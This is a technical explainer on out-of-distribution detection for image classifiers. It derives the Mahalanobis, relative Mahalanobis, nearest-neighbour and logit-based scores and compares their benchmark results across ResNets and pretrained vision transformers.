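# Why Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors work well on vision transformers and large pretrained models

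## How do distance scores and logit scores tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones?

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input belongs to any of the classes a classifier learned in training. It is needed because an ordinary image classifier always returns one of its own class names. An animal classifier given a photograph of a car returns an animal, sometimes with high confidence. A detector runs alongside the classifier, computes a single score for each input, and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold.

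An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same kind of data, and the same classes, as the training set. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it shows none of those classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, separates the two by class rather than image quality, so a blurry photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier with a dog class.

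Most detectors that work on a finished classifier without retraining it use either logit scores or distance scores. Logit scores are computed from the classifier's outputs, while distance scores measure how far the input's internal representation lies from those of the training images. Both kinds are still standard. *MahaVar* (2026), which proposes a new distance score, includes three logit scores (MSP, MaxLogit and Energy) and two distance scores (the Mahalanobis distance and the k-nearest-neighbour score) among its baselines.

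### From an image to class scores

An image classifier has two parts. A deep stack of layers turns the image into a vector of $d$ numbers, the features $z$. A final linear layer then turns the features into $K$ logits, one for each class. The logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k = w_k^\top z + b_k,$$

where training sets the weight vector $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

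$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}.$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

The deep stack comes in two main designs. A convolutional network passes small filters across the image, so each layer combines neighbouring positions into slightly larger patterns. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNets, a well-known family of convolutional networks. Just before the linear layer, a ResNet averages the filter responses over the whole image.

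A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. The model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) turns each patch into a vector and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. Layers of self-attention then mix information across the whole image, since each vector can draw on all the others. The final state of the class token serves as the feature vector, whose length $d$ is 768 in the base-size model.

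He and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on the target dataset alone. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained theirs in two stages. In pretraining, the network is trained on a large general dataset, such as ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in about 21,000 classes. In fine-tuning, a new final layer with $K$ outputs replaces the old one, and training continues on a smaller target dataset, often ImageNet-1k, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes.

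Vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1k alone, without strong regularisation, were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. Pretraining on larger datasets closed or reversed the gap, so strong vision transformers are often heavily pretrained. A single comparison between a transformer and a small ResNet therefore can't show whether the architecture or the pretraining helps a detector.

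### Near, far, and how to keep score

Near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training classes, are much harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, which differ from those classes in obvious ways. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021), CIFAR-10 is near-OOD for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, is far-OOD for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small colour images with 10 and 100 classes.

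Papers draw the line between near-OOD and far-OOD data differently. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines near-OOD sets as differing from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD sets as also differing visibly in style. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) uses a looser definition based on closeness in meaning or appearance.

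These definitions are hard to apply to ImageNet-1k, because its 1,000 classes are so varied that it is unclear what should count as near. Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. The near group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21k, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that its makers selected by hand. The far group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. This grouping is somewhat circular, because "near" mainly describes how difficult a set is for detectors and only secondarily how similar it is to ImageNet-1k.

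Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because a detector that accepts every input has high accuracy when OOD inputs are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, instead used the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. Random guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%.

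The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%. Because the threshold depends on the 5% of ID inputs with the most OOD-like scores, a small group of unusual ID images can change FPR95 a lot while barely changing the AUROC.

Not all papers define FPR95 the same way. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives. Read literally, their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that a detector flags as OOD when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. The AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive.

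### Scores that read the logits

The simplest logit score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), $\max_k p_k$, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. OOD inputs tend to get lower values than ID ones, so a low value is a useful sign that an input is OOD. But the values themselves are misleading. A network for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, because the exponential in the softmax turns modest gaps between logits into probabilities close to 1.

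Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, found a second weakness, which appears when a classifier has many similar classes. A clear photograph of a dog may produce high logits for two lookalike breeds, which splits the probability between them. If two logits equal 10 and the other 998 equal 0, the MSP is 0.49, even though the image is familiar. Subtracting 8 from every logit lowers the evidence for every class but leaves the MSP at 0.49.

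To fix this, they propose MaxLogit, which scores an input by its largest logit, $\max_k f_k$. The score is 10 in the first case and 2 in the second, and a low score suggests an OOD input.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, put all the logits into one number:

$$E = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k}.$$

High energy suggests an OOD input. (The general formula has a temperature setting, which drops out at the value 1.) The largest logit dominates the sum, so $-E$ always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus $\log K$, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 classes. Energy is therefore a smoothed relative of MaxLogit. Its link to MSP is exact:

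$$\log(\text{MSP}) = \max_k f_k + E.$$

If every logit rises by 5, the first term on the right rises by 5 and the second falls by 5, so MSP stays the same. MaxLogit and Energy change because they depend on the overall height of the logits. Liu and colleagues give an example in which one CIFAR-10 image and one SVHN image are run through a CIFAR-10 classifier. The top probabilities were nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

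The ordinary training loss does not force the overall level of the logits to track familiarity. It depends on the logits only through the softmax, so adding a constant to all the logits of one image changes Energy and MaxLogit but not the loss. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that energy lines up with the probability density of the inputs because training lowers the energy of the training images, but the loss alone does not guarantee this. The level of the logits may still track familiarity in a given network, but that has to be measured.

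All three logit scores need nothing from the training data once the classifier exists. Only the threshold calls for some ID inputs.

### Scores that measure distance

Distance scores bypass the final layer and work on $z$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis distance (MD) to the detection of OOD inputs in this form. It takes one pass over the training set to estimate a mean for each class and a single shared covariance matrix:

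$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top.$$

Here $y_i$ is the class label of training image $i$, $N_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$, and $N$ is the total. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features scatter around their own class mean, averaged over the classes. For a new input,

$$\text{MD}(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

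This is a squared distance, though its name leaves out "squared". A high value suggests an OOD input. Because of the matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$, a step of a given length adds more to the distance along directions in which class members vary less.

For a base-size vision transformer on ImageNet-1k, the class means contain 768,000 numbers and the covariance matrix contains 295,296 distinct ones. One practical reason for sharing a single matrix across classes is that a separate matrix for each class would require estimating 295,296 numbers from about 1,300 images.

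Lee and colleagues refined MD by nudging each input slightly before measuring it and by combining distances from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), the field has since moved to using only the features just before the final layer. In that form, MD has no settings to tune.

Ren and colleagues proposed a variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD). It needs one more Gaussian, which they fit to all the training features with no regard to class. If $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are its mean and covariance, then

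$$\text{RMD}(z) = \text{MD}(z) - (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

Up to scaling and a constant, this score compares how probable the features are under the nearest class with how probable they are under the training data as a whole. It therefore discounts variation that all images share. A high value suggests an OOD input.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussians altogether. Their k-nearest-neighbour score (KNN) first divides every feature vector by its length, so that only its direction counts. It then takes the distance from the new input to its $k$-th closest training example:

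$$\text{KNN}(z) = \left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} - \frac{z_{(k)}}{\lVert z_{(k)}\rVert} \right\rVert.$$

Sun and colleagues found that simple nearest-neighbour distances in a standard classifier's features did not work well, and they name normalisation, which divides each feature vector by its length, as one of the keys to the method.

KNN needs no class labels, class means or covariance matrix, so it avoids inverting a matrix, which can be numerically unstable. But it has to store the features of every training image, which amounts to nearly a billion numbers for a base-size vision transformer on ImageNet-1k. It also requires a choice of $k$. Sun and colleagues tried ten values between 1 and 5,000 and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. Unlike MD, KNN does not rescale each direction separately, so every direction counts the same on the sphere of normalised features.

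### Why Gaussian classes lead to a softmax

The original motive for MD was a piece of classical statistics. Suppose that the features of each class $c$ follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ that all classes share, and let $\beta_c$ be the share of class $c$ in the data. The density of class $c$ at $z$ is then proportional to the exponential of $-\tfrac12 (z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$. Multiplied out, that exponent is

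$$-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;-\; \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

Bayes' rule turns densities into class probabilities: multiply the density of class $c$ by $\beta_c$, and divide by the sum of the same products over all classes. The first term of the exponent does not depend on $c$. It contributes the same factor to the numerator and to every part of the denominator, so it cancels. What remains is

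$$P(c\mid z) = \frac{e^{w_c^\top z + b_c}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^\top z + b_j}}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \quad b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c.$$

This is exactly a linear layer followed by a softmax. The result depends on all classes sharing one covariance matrix. If each class had its own, the quadratic term would differ between classes and would not cancel in the division, so in general no linear layer could produce the same result.

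Lee and colleagues then reasoned in the opposite direction, suggesting that because a trained classifier ends in a linear layer and a softmax, its features might follow Gaussians with a shared covariance. If they do, the density of the nearest class is a natural measure of how typical an input is, and the logarithm of that density is $-\tfrac12\text{MD}$ plus a constant. As support, they classified test images by the nearest class mean under MD, which matched the softmax's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

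Gaussian classes imply a softmax, but the reverse is a guess, and the paper's wording is tentative ("might also follow"). Non-Gaussian classes can produce a softmax too. If every class density is multiplied by the same function of $z$, that function cancels just as the quadratic term did, apart from constants that the $b_c$ absorb. The accuracy test can't show whether the classes are Gaussian, because picking the nearest class mean only compares distances, and the common term drops out of that comparison too.

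Others have challenged the Gaussian assumption. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call it implausible that all classes share one covariance. A softmax layer compares features by inner products, so they expect each class to stretch outward from the origin in its own direction, which a set of identical ellipses would describe badly. Sun and colleagues tested the features of each class for normality, and the test rejected the Gaussian form. But with enough images such a test rejects even slight departures from normality, so the result doesn't show that the features are far from Gaussian.

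MD can be computed even when the features are not Gaussian, because it needs only means and a covariance matrix. But Gaussian features cannot then explain why it works well.

The derivation also pins down how the two families relate. If the classes are equally common and the logits have the Gaussian form above, then, leaving the constant $\log\beta_c$ out of the logits,

$$\text{MD}(z) = z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - 2\max_c f_c.$$

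In this idealised setting, MD is MaxLogit (with its sign reversed and doubled) plus the one quantity that the softmax discards.

### Two points in a plane

A toy example with two features illustrates the difference. Two equally common classes have means at (0, 0) and (6, 0) and share a diagonal covariance matrix with entries 4 and 0.04. Each class therefore has a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.2 along the second, so the classes form two long, thin ellipses that lie end to end.

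Point A = (3, 0) is halfway between the means. Its squared distance to each is 3²/4 = 2.25, so the softmax gives each class a probability of 0.5. Point B = (0, 1) is directly above the first mean. Its squared distance to that mean is 0²/4 + 1²/0.04 = 25, and to the other it is 6²/4 + 25 = 34. The softmax depends on half the difference, 4.5, and gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−4.5)) = 0.99.

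The table compares both points with the first class mean, which is as typical as a point can be. Adding the same constant to both logits changes MaxLogit and Energy but not the softmax, so the table uses logits that sum to zero to fix that constant.

| Score | Suggests OOD when | Class mean (0, 0) | A = (3, 0) | B = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | low | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| MaxLogit | low | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
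| Energy | high | −2.26 | −0.69 | −2.26 |
| MD | high | 0 | 2.25 | 25 |
| RMD | high | −0.69 | 2.25 | −0.69 |

If each threshold is set to accept 95% of points from the two classes, the MSP threshold is about 0.64 and the MD threshold is between 5 and 6. MSP then flags A but accepts B, while MD does the opposite. Accepting A is reasonable by MD's standard, since more than a quarter of class members lie farther from their nearest mean than A does. B is five standard deviations out along the narrow axis, and class members almost never lie that far out in that direction.

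No threshold would let MSP separate B from the class mean. Both weight vectors are zero along the second axis, so the two points have the same logits. In a real network, the weight vectors might share a component along that axis. The MaxLogit and Energy scores would then differ between the two points, but the MSP score still would not.

RMD behaves like the logit scores in this example because the Gaussian for the whole training set is as narrow along the second axis as the class Gaussians, so the two penalties cancel. The table omits KNN because KNN divides each feature vector by its length, which makes its result depend on where the origin lies, and here the origin is a class mean.

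Input A has ordinary features but an uncertain class, while B has a clear class but features that almost no training image has. Which kind of score works better in practice depends on whether real OOD images resemble A or B, and that varies between networks.

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that Mahalanobis distance (MD) beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) on pretrained and fine-tuned vision transformers and on a large pretrained convolutional network. MD did worse than MSP on convolutional networks that Ren and colleagues trained from scratch on the CIFAR datasets. But pretraining does not guarantee that MD will work well. Müller and Hein describe one pretrained vision transformer on which MD gives leading results, and others that classify equally well but on which MD does much worse.

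The Mahalanobis formula is the same for every network, and for ImageNet-1k classifiers the means and covariance come from the same training images. Differences in how well the score works must therefore come from how each network arranges its features, or from what the OOD test images have in common with its pretraining data.

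## On which models do distance scores win, and on which do they lose?

MD is usually a poor detector on standard ResNets trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100 with the ordinary classification loss. For ImageNet-1k, they used a ready-made ResNet-50 from torchvision, a public library of vision models. The table shows each score's AUROC in percent, averaged separately over the near-OOD and far-OOD test sets. These results date from 2023 and 2024.

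| Network and training data | MSP, near | MD, near | RMD, near | MSP, far | MD, far | RMD, far | KNN, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 84.2 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 89.7 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 58.7 | 80.2 | 77.8 | 69.4 | 82.9 | 82.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 76.0 | 55.4 | 77.0 | 85.2 | 74.3 | 86.4 | 90.2 |

MD lost to MSP in all six comparisons. Its near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1k was 55.4, not much better than random guessing. An ensemble version, closer to the original multi-layer method of Lee and colleagues, scored 49.7. MD also varied more across the three CIFAR-10 training runs, where its near-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, against 0.25 for MSP.

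On these ResNets, RMD and KNN don't share MD's problem. RMD beats MSP in five of the six comparisons and is a tenth of a point behind in the sixth. KNN is the best of the four scores on CIFAR-10, with 90.6 on near-OOD data. On ImageNet-1k, KNN gets 71.1 on near-OOD data, five points below MSP, and 90.2 on far-OOD data, five points above MSP.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two transformers trained on ImageNet-1k alone: ViT-B/16, the base-size vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, and a small Swin transformer, whose attention works within local windows of the image. RMD worked much better on them than on ResNet-50. ReAct and ASH, the two best detectors on ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers. Before computing the logits, ReAct caps large feature values and ASH removes small ones. Overall, the transformers were not clearly better at detection than ResNet-50, although their classification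 accuracy was about five points higher.

None of these results cover distance scores on heavily pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues did evaluate two such models, CLIP (trained on pairs of images and captions) and DINOv2 (trained on images without labels), but they ran only MSP and MaxLogit on them.

### The NINCO results: best single detector, mediocre average

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein's *In or Out?* (2023) is a much broader comparison. They built the NINCO test set and ran eleven detection methods on 26 ImageNet-1k classifiers, 14 of which were pretrained on other or larger datasets. They calculated FPR95 for each of NINCO's 64 OOD classes and averaged the results, so each class counts equally, however many images it has.

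The best single detector was MD on a base-size vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. It wrongly accepted 27.5% of the OOD images, against 37.8% for MaxLogit and 51.9% for MSP. KNN on the same features accepted 62.7%.

MD looks much less impressive across the whole set of classifiers. Averaging the published figures over all 26 gives this ranking:

| Score | Mean FPR95 on NINCO | Classifiers on which it beats MSP |
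|---|---|---|
| RMD | 54.7 | 22 of 26 |
| MaxLogit | 60.2 | 16 of 26 |
| MD | 61.2 | 15 of 26 |
| MSP | 62.9 | – |
| KNN | 65.8 | 10 of 26 |

RMD was the most consistent method, and two scores based on the angle between an input's features and a class direction came close behind, with 55.9 and 57.0. MD did worst on an EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained partly on a dataset of 300 million images, where it accepted 87.4% of the OOD images and MSP accepted 63.2%.

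Even the best combination, MD on a pretrained vision transformer, failed on some classes. It accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier mostly labelled as sea lions, and 84% of the photographs of doughnuts, which the classifier labelled as bagels.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black or plain white ones, and counted a detector as failing on a set if it accepted more than 10% of the images. MD and RMD each failed on several sets with at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. On a pretrained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, MD accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. MD accepted none of them on the pretrained vision transformer.

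### Forty-four ImageNet models

Müller and Hein made the largest comparison, running the main detectors on 44 public ImageNet-1k models and the same five test sets that Zhang and colleagues use. The table averages over all 44 models. Among the methods it includes, GEN is a newer logit score that computes a kind of entropy from the softmax probabilities. ViM measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features, and adds that to the logits as if it were one more class.

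| Score | FPR95, all five sets | FPR95, near-OOD | FPR95, far-OOD | FPR95, NINCO only | AUROC, all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 58.9 | 85.0 |
| Energy | 53.0 | 64.0 | 45.7 | 58.6 | 81.5 |
| MaxLogit | 49.0 | 62.0 | 40.4 | 55.2 | 84.4 |
| GEN | 43.6 | 60.5 | 32.3 | 52.0 | 88.4 |
| KNN | 48.9 | 69.5 | 35.1 | 61.5 | 86.6 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 62.7 | 28.1 | 54.9 | 89.1 |
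| MD | 42.5 | 62.5 | 29.1 | 53.8 | 89.1 |
| RMD | 41.8 | 58.8 | 30.5 | 49.2 | 89.8 |

Averaged over all five sets, MD beats MaxLogit by 6.5 points of FPR95. It has the lower FPR95 on 36 of the 44 models, and it beats MSP on 41. (Müller and Hein's own variant, which normalises the features first, does better than anything in the table.)

The advantage of distance scores depends a lot on which logit score they are compared with, though. GEN is only about one point behind MD on average, and it beats MD on 20 of the 44 models. Distance scores therefore look much stronger in a paper that compares MD only with MSP than in one that includes GEN.

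Whether distance scores win also depends on the test data. MD leads MaxLogit by 11 points on far-OOD images but trails it by half a point on near-OOD images. NINCO is the cleaner of the two near-OOD sets because every image was checked for ImageNet-1k objects. On NINCO, MD leads MaxLogit by 1.4 points and trails GEN by 1.8. RMD is the only distance score in the table with a clear lead on near-OOD data.

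KNN, by contrast, beats MaxLogit on 21 models, loses on 22 and ties on one. It performs well on far-OOD data but has the worst near-OOD average in the table.

MD's average lead over MaxLogit is nearly twice as large on convolutional networks as on transformers. On the 28 transformers, MD averages 40.0 and MaxLogit 45.0. On the 15 convolutional networks, the averages are 45.8 and 54.8, even though that group includes the worst MD result of all. (The remaining model belongs to neither family.) The groups aren't matched, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, but it does show that MD doesn't simply win on transformers and lose on convolutional networks.

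### The models behind the averages

Averages hide most of the interesting detail, so the next table gives FPR95 over the five test sets for eight of the 44 models. "Augreg" is a training recipe that combines data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) with regularisation, and "augreg2" is a later version.

| Model | MSP | MaxLogit | KNN | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet-21k, augreg | 40.2 | 30.0 | 50.6 | 21.0 |
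| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k, augreg | 46.5 | 34.6 | 54.3 | 25.7 |
| SigLIP transformer, image–caption pairs | 45.5 | 41.8 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k only | 72.0 | 75.8 | 67.8 | 49.5 |
| SwinV2-B, ImageNet-21k | 43.4 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP and ImageNet-12k | 42.2 | 37.2 | 35.6 | 43.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k, augreg2 | 55.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 54.2 |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive loss | 54.0 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 95.5 |

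MD does especially well on the two augreg transformers, but they are among the worst models for KNN, which loses even to MSP on both. On the SigLIP model, however, MD and KNN are level and both beat MaxLogit by 13 points. Good results for one distance score therefore don't imply good results for the other, even though both use the same feature vectors.

SwinV2-B is the standard example of a strong pretrained transformer on which MD fails. Its ImageNet-1k accuracy is 87.1%, compared with 84.5% for the augreg ViT-B/16. MD fails only on near-OOD data, where its FPR95 is 69.8, compared with 45.6 for MaxLogit. On far-OOD data, MD still does better than MaxLogit, with an FPR95 of 22.7 compared with 28.4.

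Whether MD beats MaxLogit also depends on the measure, and several of MD's well-known failures occur only at the strict threshold that FPR95 uses. On NINCO, MD on SwinV2-B is 20 points worse than MaxLogit by FPR95 but two points better by AUROC (89.4 against 87.5). A small group of ID images with very large distances could produce this difference. Across the five test sets, MaxLogit beats MD on eight of the 44 models by FPR95, but on only four by AUROC.

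MD does little better than guessing on the contrastive ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 95.5 and an AUROC of 52.9. This is surprising because a supervised contrastive loss trains a network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart, which would seem to suit MD. KNN gives the best result in that row of the table. KNN also beats MD on CIFAR-100 with a contrastive ResNet-34, where its FPR95 is 66.9 and MD's is 93.8.

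### Three ResNet-50s, three answers

The table's result for the ordinary ResNet-50 contradicts the result that opened this section. Zhang and colleagues found that MD loses badly to MSP on a ResNet-50, but Müller and Hein found that MD wins by more than 20 points. Both teams used the same five test sets, and both networks were trained only on ImageNet-1k.

They are different networks, however. The one that Zhang and colleagues used classifies 76.2% of ImageNet-1k images correctly, and the other, a later torchvision release, 80.9%. Putting both on the same scale, as average AUROC over the five sets, gives the following:

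| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | MSP | MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 76.2 | 81.5 | 66.7 |
| Müller and Hein | 80.9 | 77.5 | 86.5 |

MSP changes by four points and MD by twenty. Differences in code might contribute a little, but probably not that much. Higher accuracy isn't a sufficient explanation either, because Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a third ResNet-50 with 80.4% accuracy, and MD still did worse than MSP on NINCO, with an FPR95 of 85.9% against 72.4%. MD's failure on ResNet-50 is specific to particular sets of trained weights.

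MD's win on the newer ResNet-50 is also partly due to the poor performance of other detectors. Energy has an FPR95 of 95.9 on that network, slightly worse than random guessing, and MaxLogit does worse than MSP. MD's FPR95 of 49.5 is clearly better, but it is still almost twice its FPR95 on the augreg ViT-B/16.

### Small images

Müller and Hein ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-100 with six OOD sets. The table below shows the FPR95 for each network. The first four networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and the last three are small convolutional networks without that pretraining.

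| Network | MSP | MaxLogit | KNN | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.0 | 31.3 | 26.5 | 26.3 |
| ViT-S/16 | 52.2 | 37.6 | 31.9 | 25.5 |
| DeiT3-S (a transformer) | 48.9 | 42.4 | 36.8 | 42.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 60.6 | 57.4 | 51.2 | 52.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 80.6 | 79.9 | 76.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.9 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 76.6 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 73.2 | 77.7 |

On the ResNet-18, MD does about as badly as the other scores. All four lie within four points of one another, and each accepts more than three quarters of the OOD images. Every score does far better on the pretrained ViT-B/32, but MaxLogit and the distance scores improve more than MSP. The share of OOD images accepted falls by 33 points for MSP and by 53 for MD.

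This ResNet-18 also behaves differently from the one at the start of the section. Averaged over the same six test sets, Zhang and colleagues' figures give an AUROC of 78.6 for MSP and 65.8 for MD, while Müller and Hein's ResNet-18 has 79.7 and 78.5. Once again, MD varies much more than MSP between two trainings of the same architecture on the same data.

On CIFAR-10, whether MD beats MaxLogit depends on which small network is used. On ResNet-18, MD's FPR95 is 69.5%, far worse than MaxLogit's 40.3%, but on ResNeXt-29 MD does better, with 41.2% against 50.4%. On a pretrained ViT-B/16 there is little room for improvement, since the FPR95 is 1.7% for MD, 2.0% for MaxLogit and 3.3% for MSP.

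### A second set of transformers

The ImageNet results can be checked against a more recent study, *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026), which compared detectors on 12 transformers, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, with the same five OOD sets. The table compares the average FPR95 on these 12 transformers with the average on the 28 transformers among Müller and Hein's models.

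| Score | 12 transformers, Janiak and colleagues | 28 transformers, Müller and Hein |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| MaxLogit | 53.0 | 45.0 |
| KNN | 40.1 | 47.6 |
| ViM | 38.2 | 38.8 |
| MD | 37.2 | 40.0 |
| RMD | 37.2 | 39.2 |

The two studies' results are similar for MSP, ViM, MD and RMD, but in the newer study KNN is 7.5 points better and MaxLogit is 8 points worse. On all 12 models in the newer study, MD beats MaxLogit and KNN beats MSP.

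The setting of $k$ may explain part of the difference for KNN. Müller and Hein used $k$ = 1,000, and ImageNet-1k has only about 1,300 training images per class. The distance to the 1,000th neighbour is therefore small only if most of a class lies close to the input, which is a hard condition for an ID image at the edge of its class to meet. But MaxLogit has no settings, so its change must come mainly from the choice of models.

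The better detector can differ between models that share a label like "CLIP". For a CLIP transformer with further training on ImageNet-12k, Janiak and colleagues report an FPR95 of 33.5 for MD and 51.9 for MaxLogit. For Müller and Hein's base-size model of the same description, the figures are 43.2 and 37.2, so MaxLogit does better. Public model libraries hold several versions of such models, which differ in image resolution and training details.

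Janiak and colleagues also tested models that were pretrained but not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. RMD's improvement over MD was largest in these models, and with RMD some of them matched or beat their fine-tuned versions on NINCO. Classification accuracy was a poor guide to OOD detection throughout, as models more than ten points apart often detected OOD images about equally well.

### What needs explaining

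It is only partly true that distance scores work well on vision transformers. MD beats the common logit scores on most recent ImageNet models, including convolutional ones. But its performance varies widely. Across the 44 models, its FPR95 ranges from 19.7 to 95.5, compared with 27.0 to 72.0 for MSP.

An explanation of the pattern therefore has to answer four questions:

- Why does MD have an FPR95 of 25.7 on one ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k and 54.2 on another, when the second is slightly the better classifier?
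- Why does MD's average lead over MaxLogit come almost entirely from far-OOD images?
- Why does KNN do so badly on the augreg transformers, where MD does best?
- Why does retraining a small ResNet, or changing its training recipe, move MD by 10 or 20 points of AUROC and MSP by only a few?

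## Is it the transformer, the pretraining or the training recipe?

The classifiers on which MD does best are mostly transformers, mostly pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and often trained with the augreg recipe. Any of these could be the cause. Ranking finished models doesn't show which, but comparisons that change one factor at a time can separate their effects, at least roughly.

MD's error rate and its lead over a logit score on the same network both matter in each comparison. Better features can help every detector, in which case MD's error rate falls but its lead may not grow, and on many models it shrinks.

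### Several architectures, one pretraining dataset

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* kept the pretraining data fixed and varied the architecture. It took public models pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned each on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data, then swapped the two datasets. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | MD, CIFAR-100 as ID | MSP, CIFAR-100 as ID | MD, CIFAR-10 as ID | MSP, CIFAR-10 as ID |
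|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| ResNet-50 feeding a ViT-B/16 | 91.7 | 96.2 | 92.1 | 98.5 | 97.8 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 | 97.9 | 96.3 |
| BiT ResNet-101, triple width | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 | 94.6 | 85.3 |
| BiT ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 95.5 | 85.9 |

BiT (Big Transfer) is a family of ResNets designed for large-scale pretraining. MLP-Mixer cuts an image into patches, as a vision transformer does, but combines them with fully connected layers instead of self-attention.

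Self-attention matters very little here. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, MD scores 95.3 on the Mixer and 95.5 on the transformer, well ahead of its scores on the ResNets. Lower accuracy may explain part of MD's poor result on the smaller ResNet, which classifies four points worse than ViT-B/16. But the larger ResNet classifies slightly better than ViT-B/16, and MD still scores five points lower on it.

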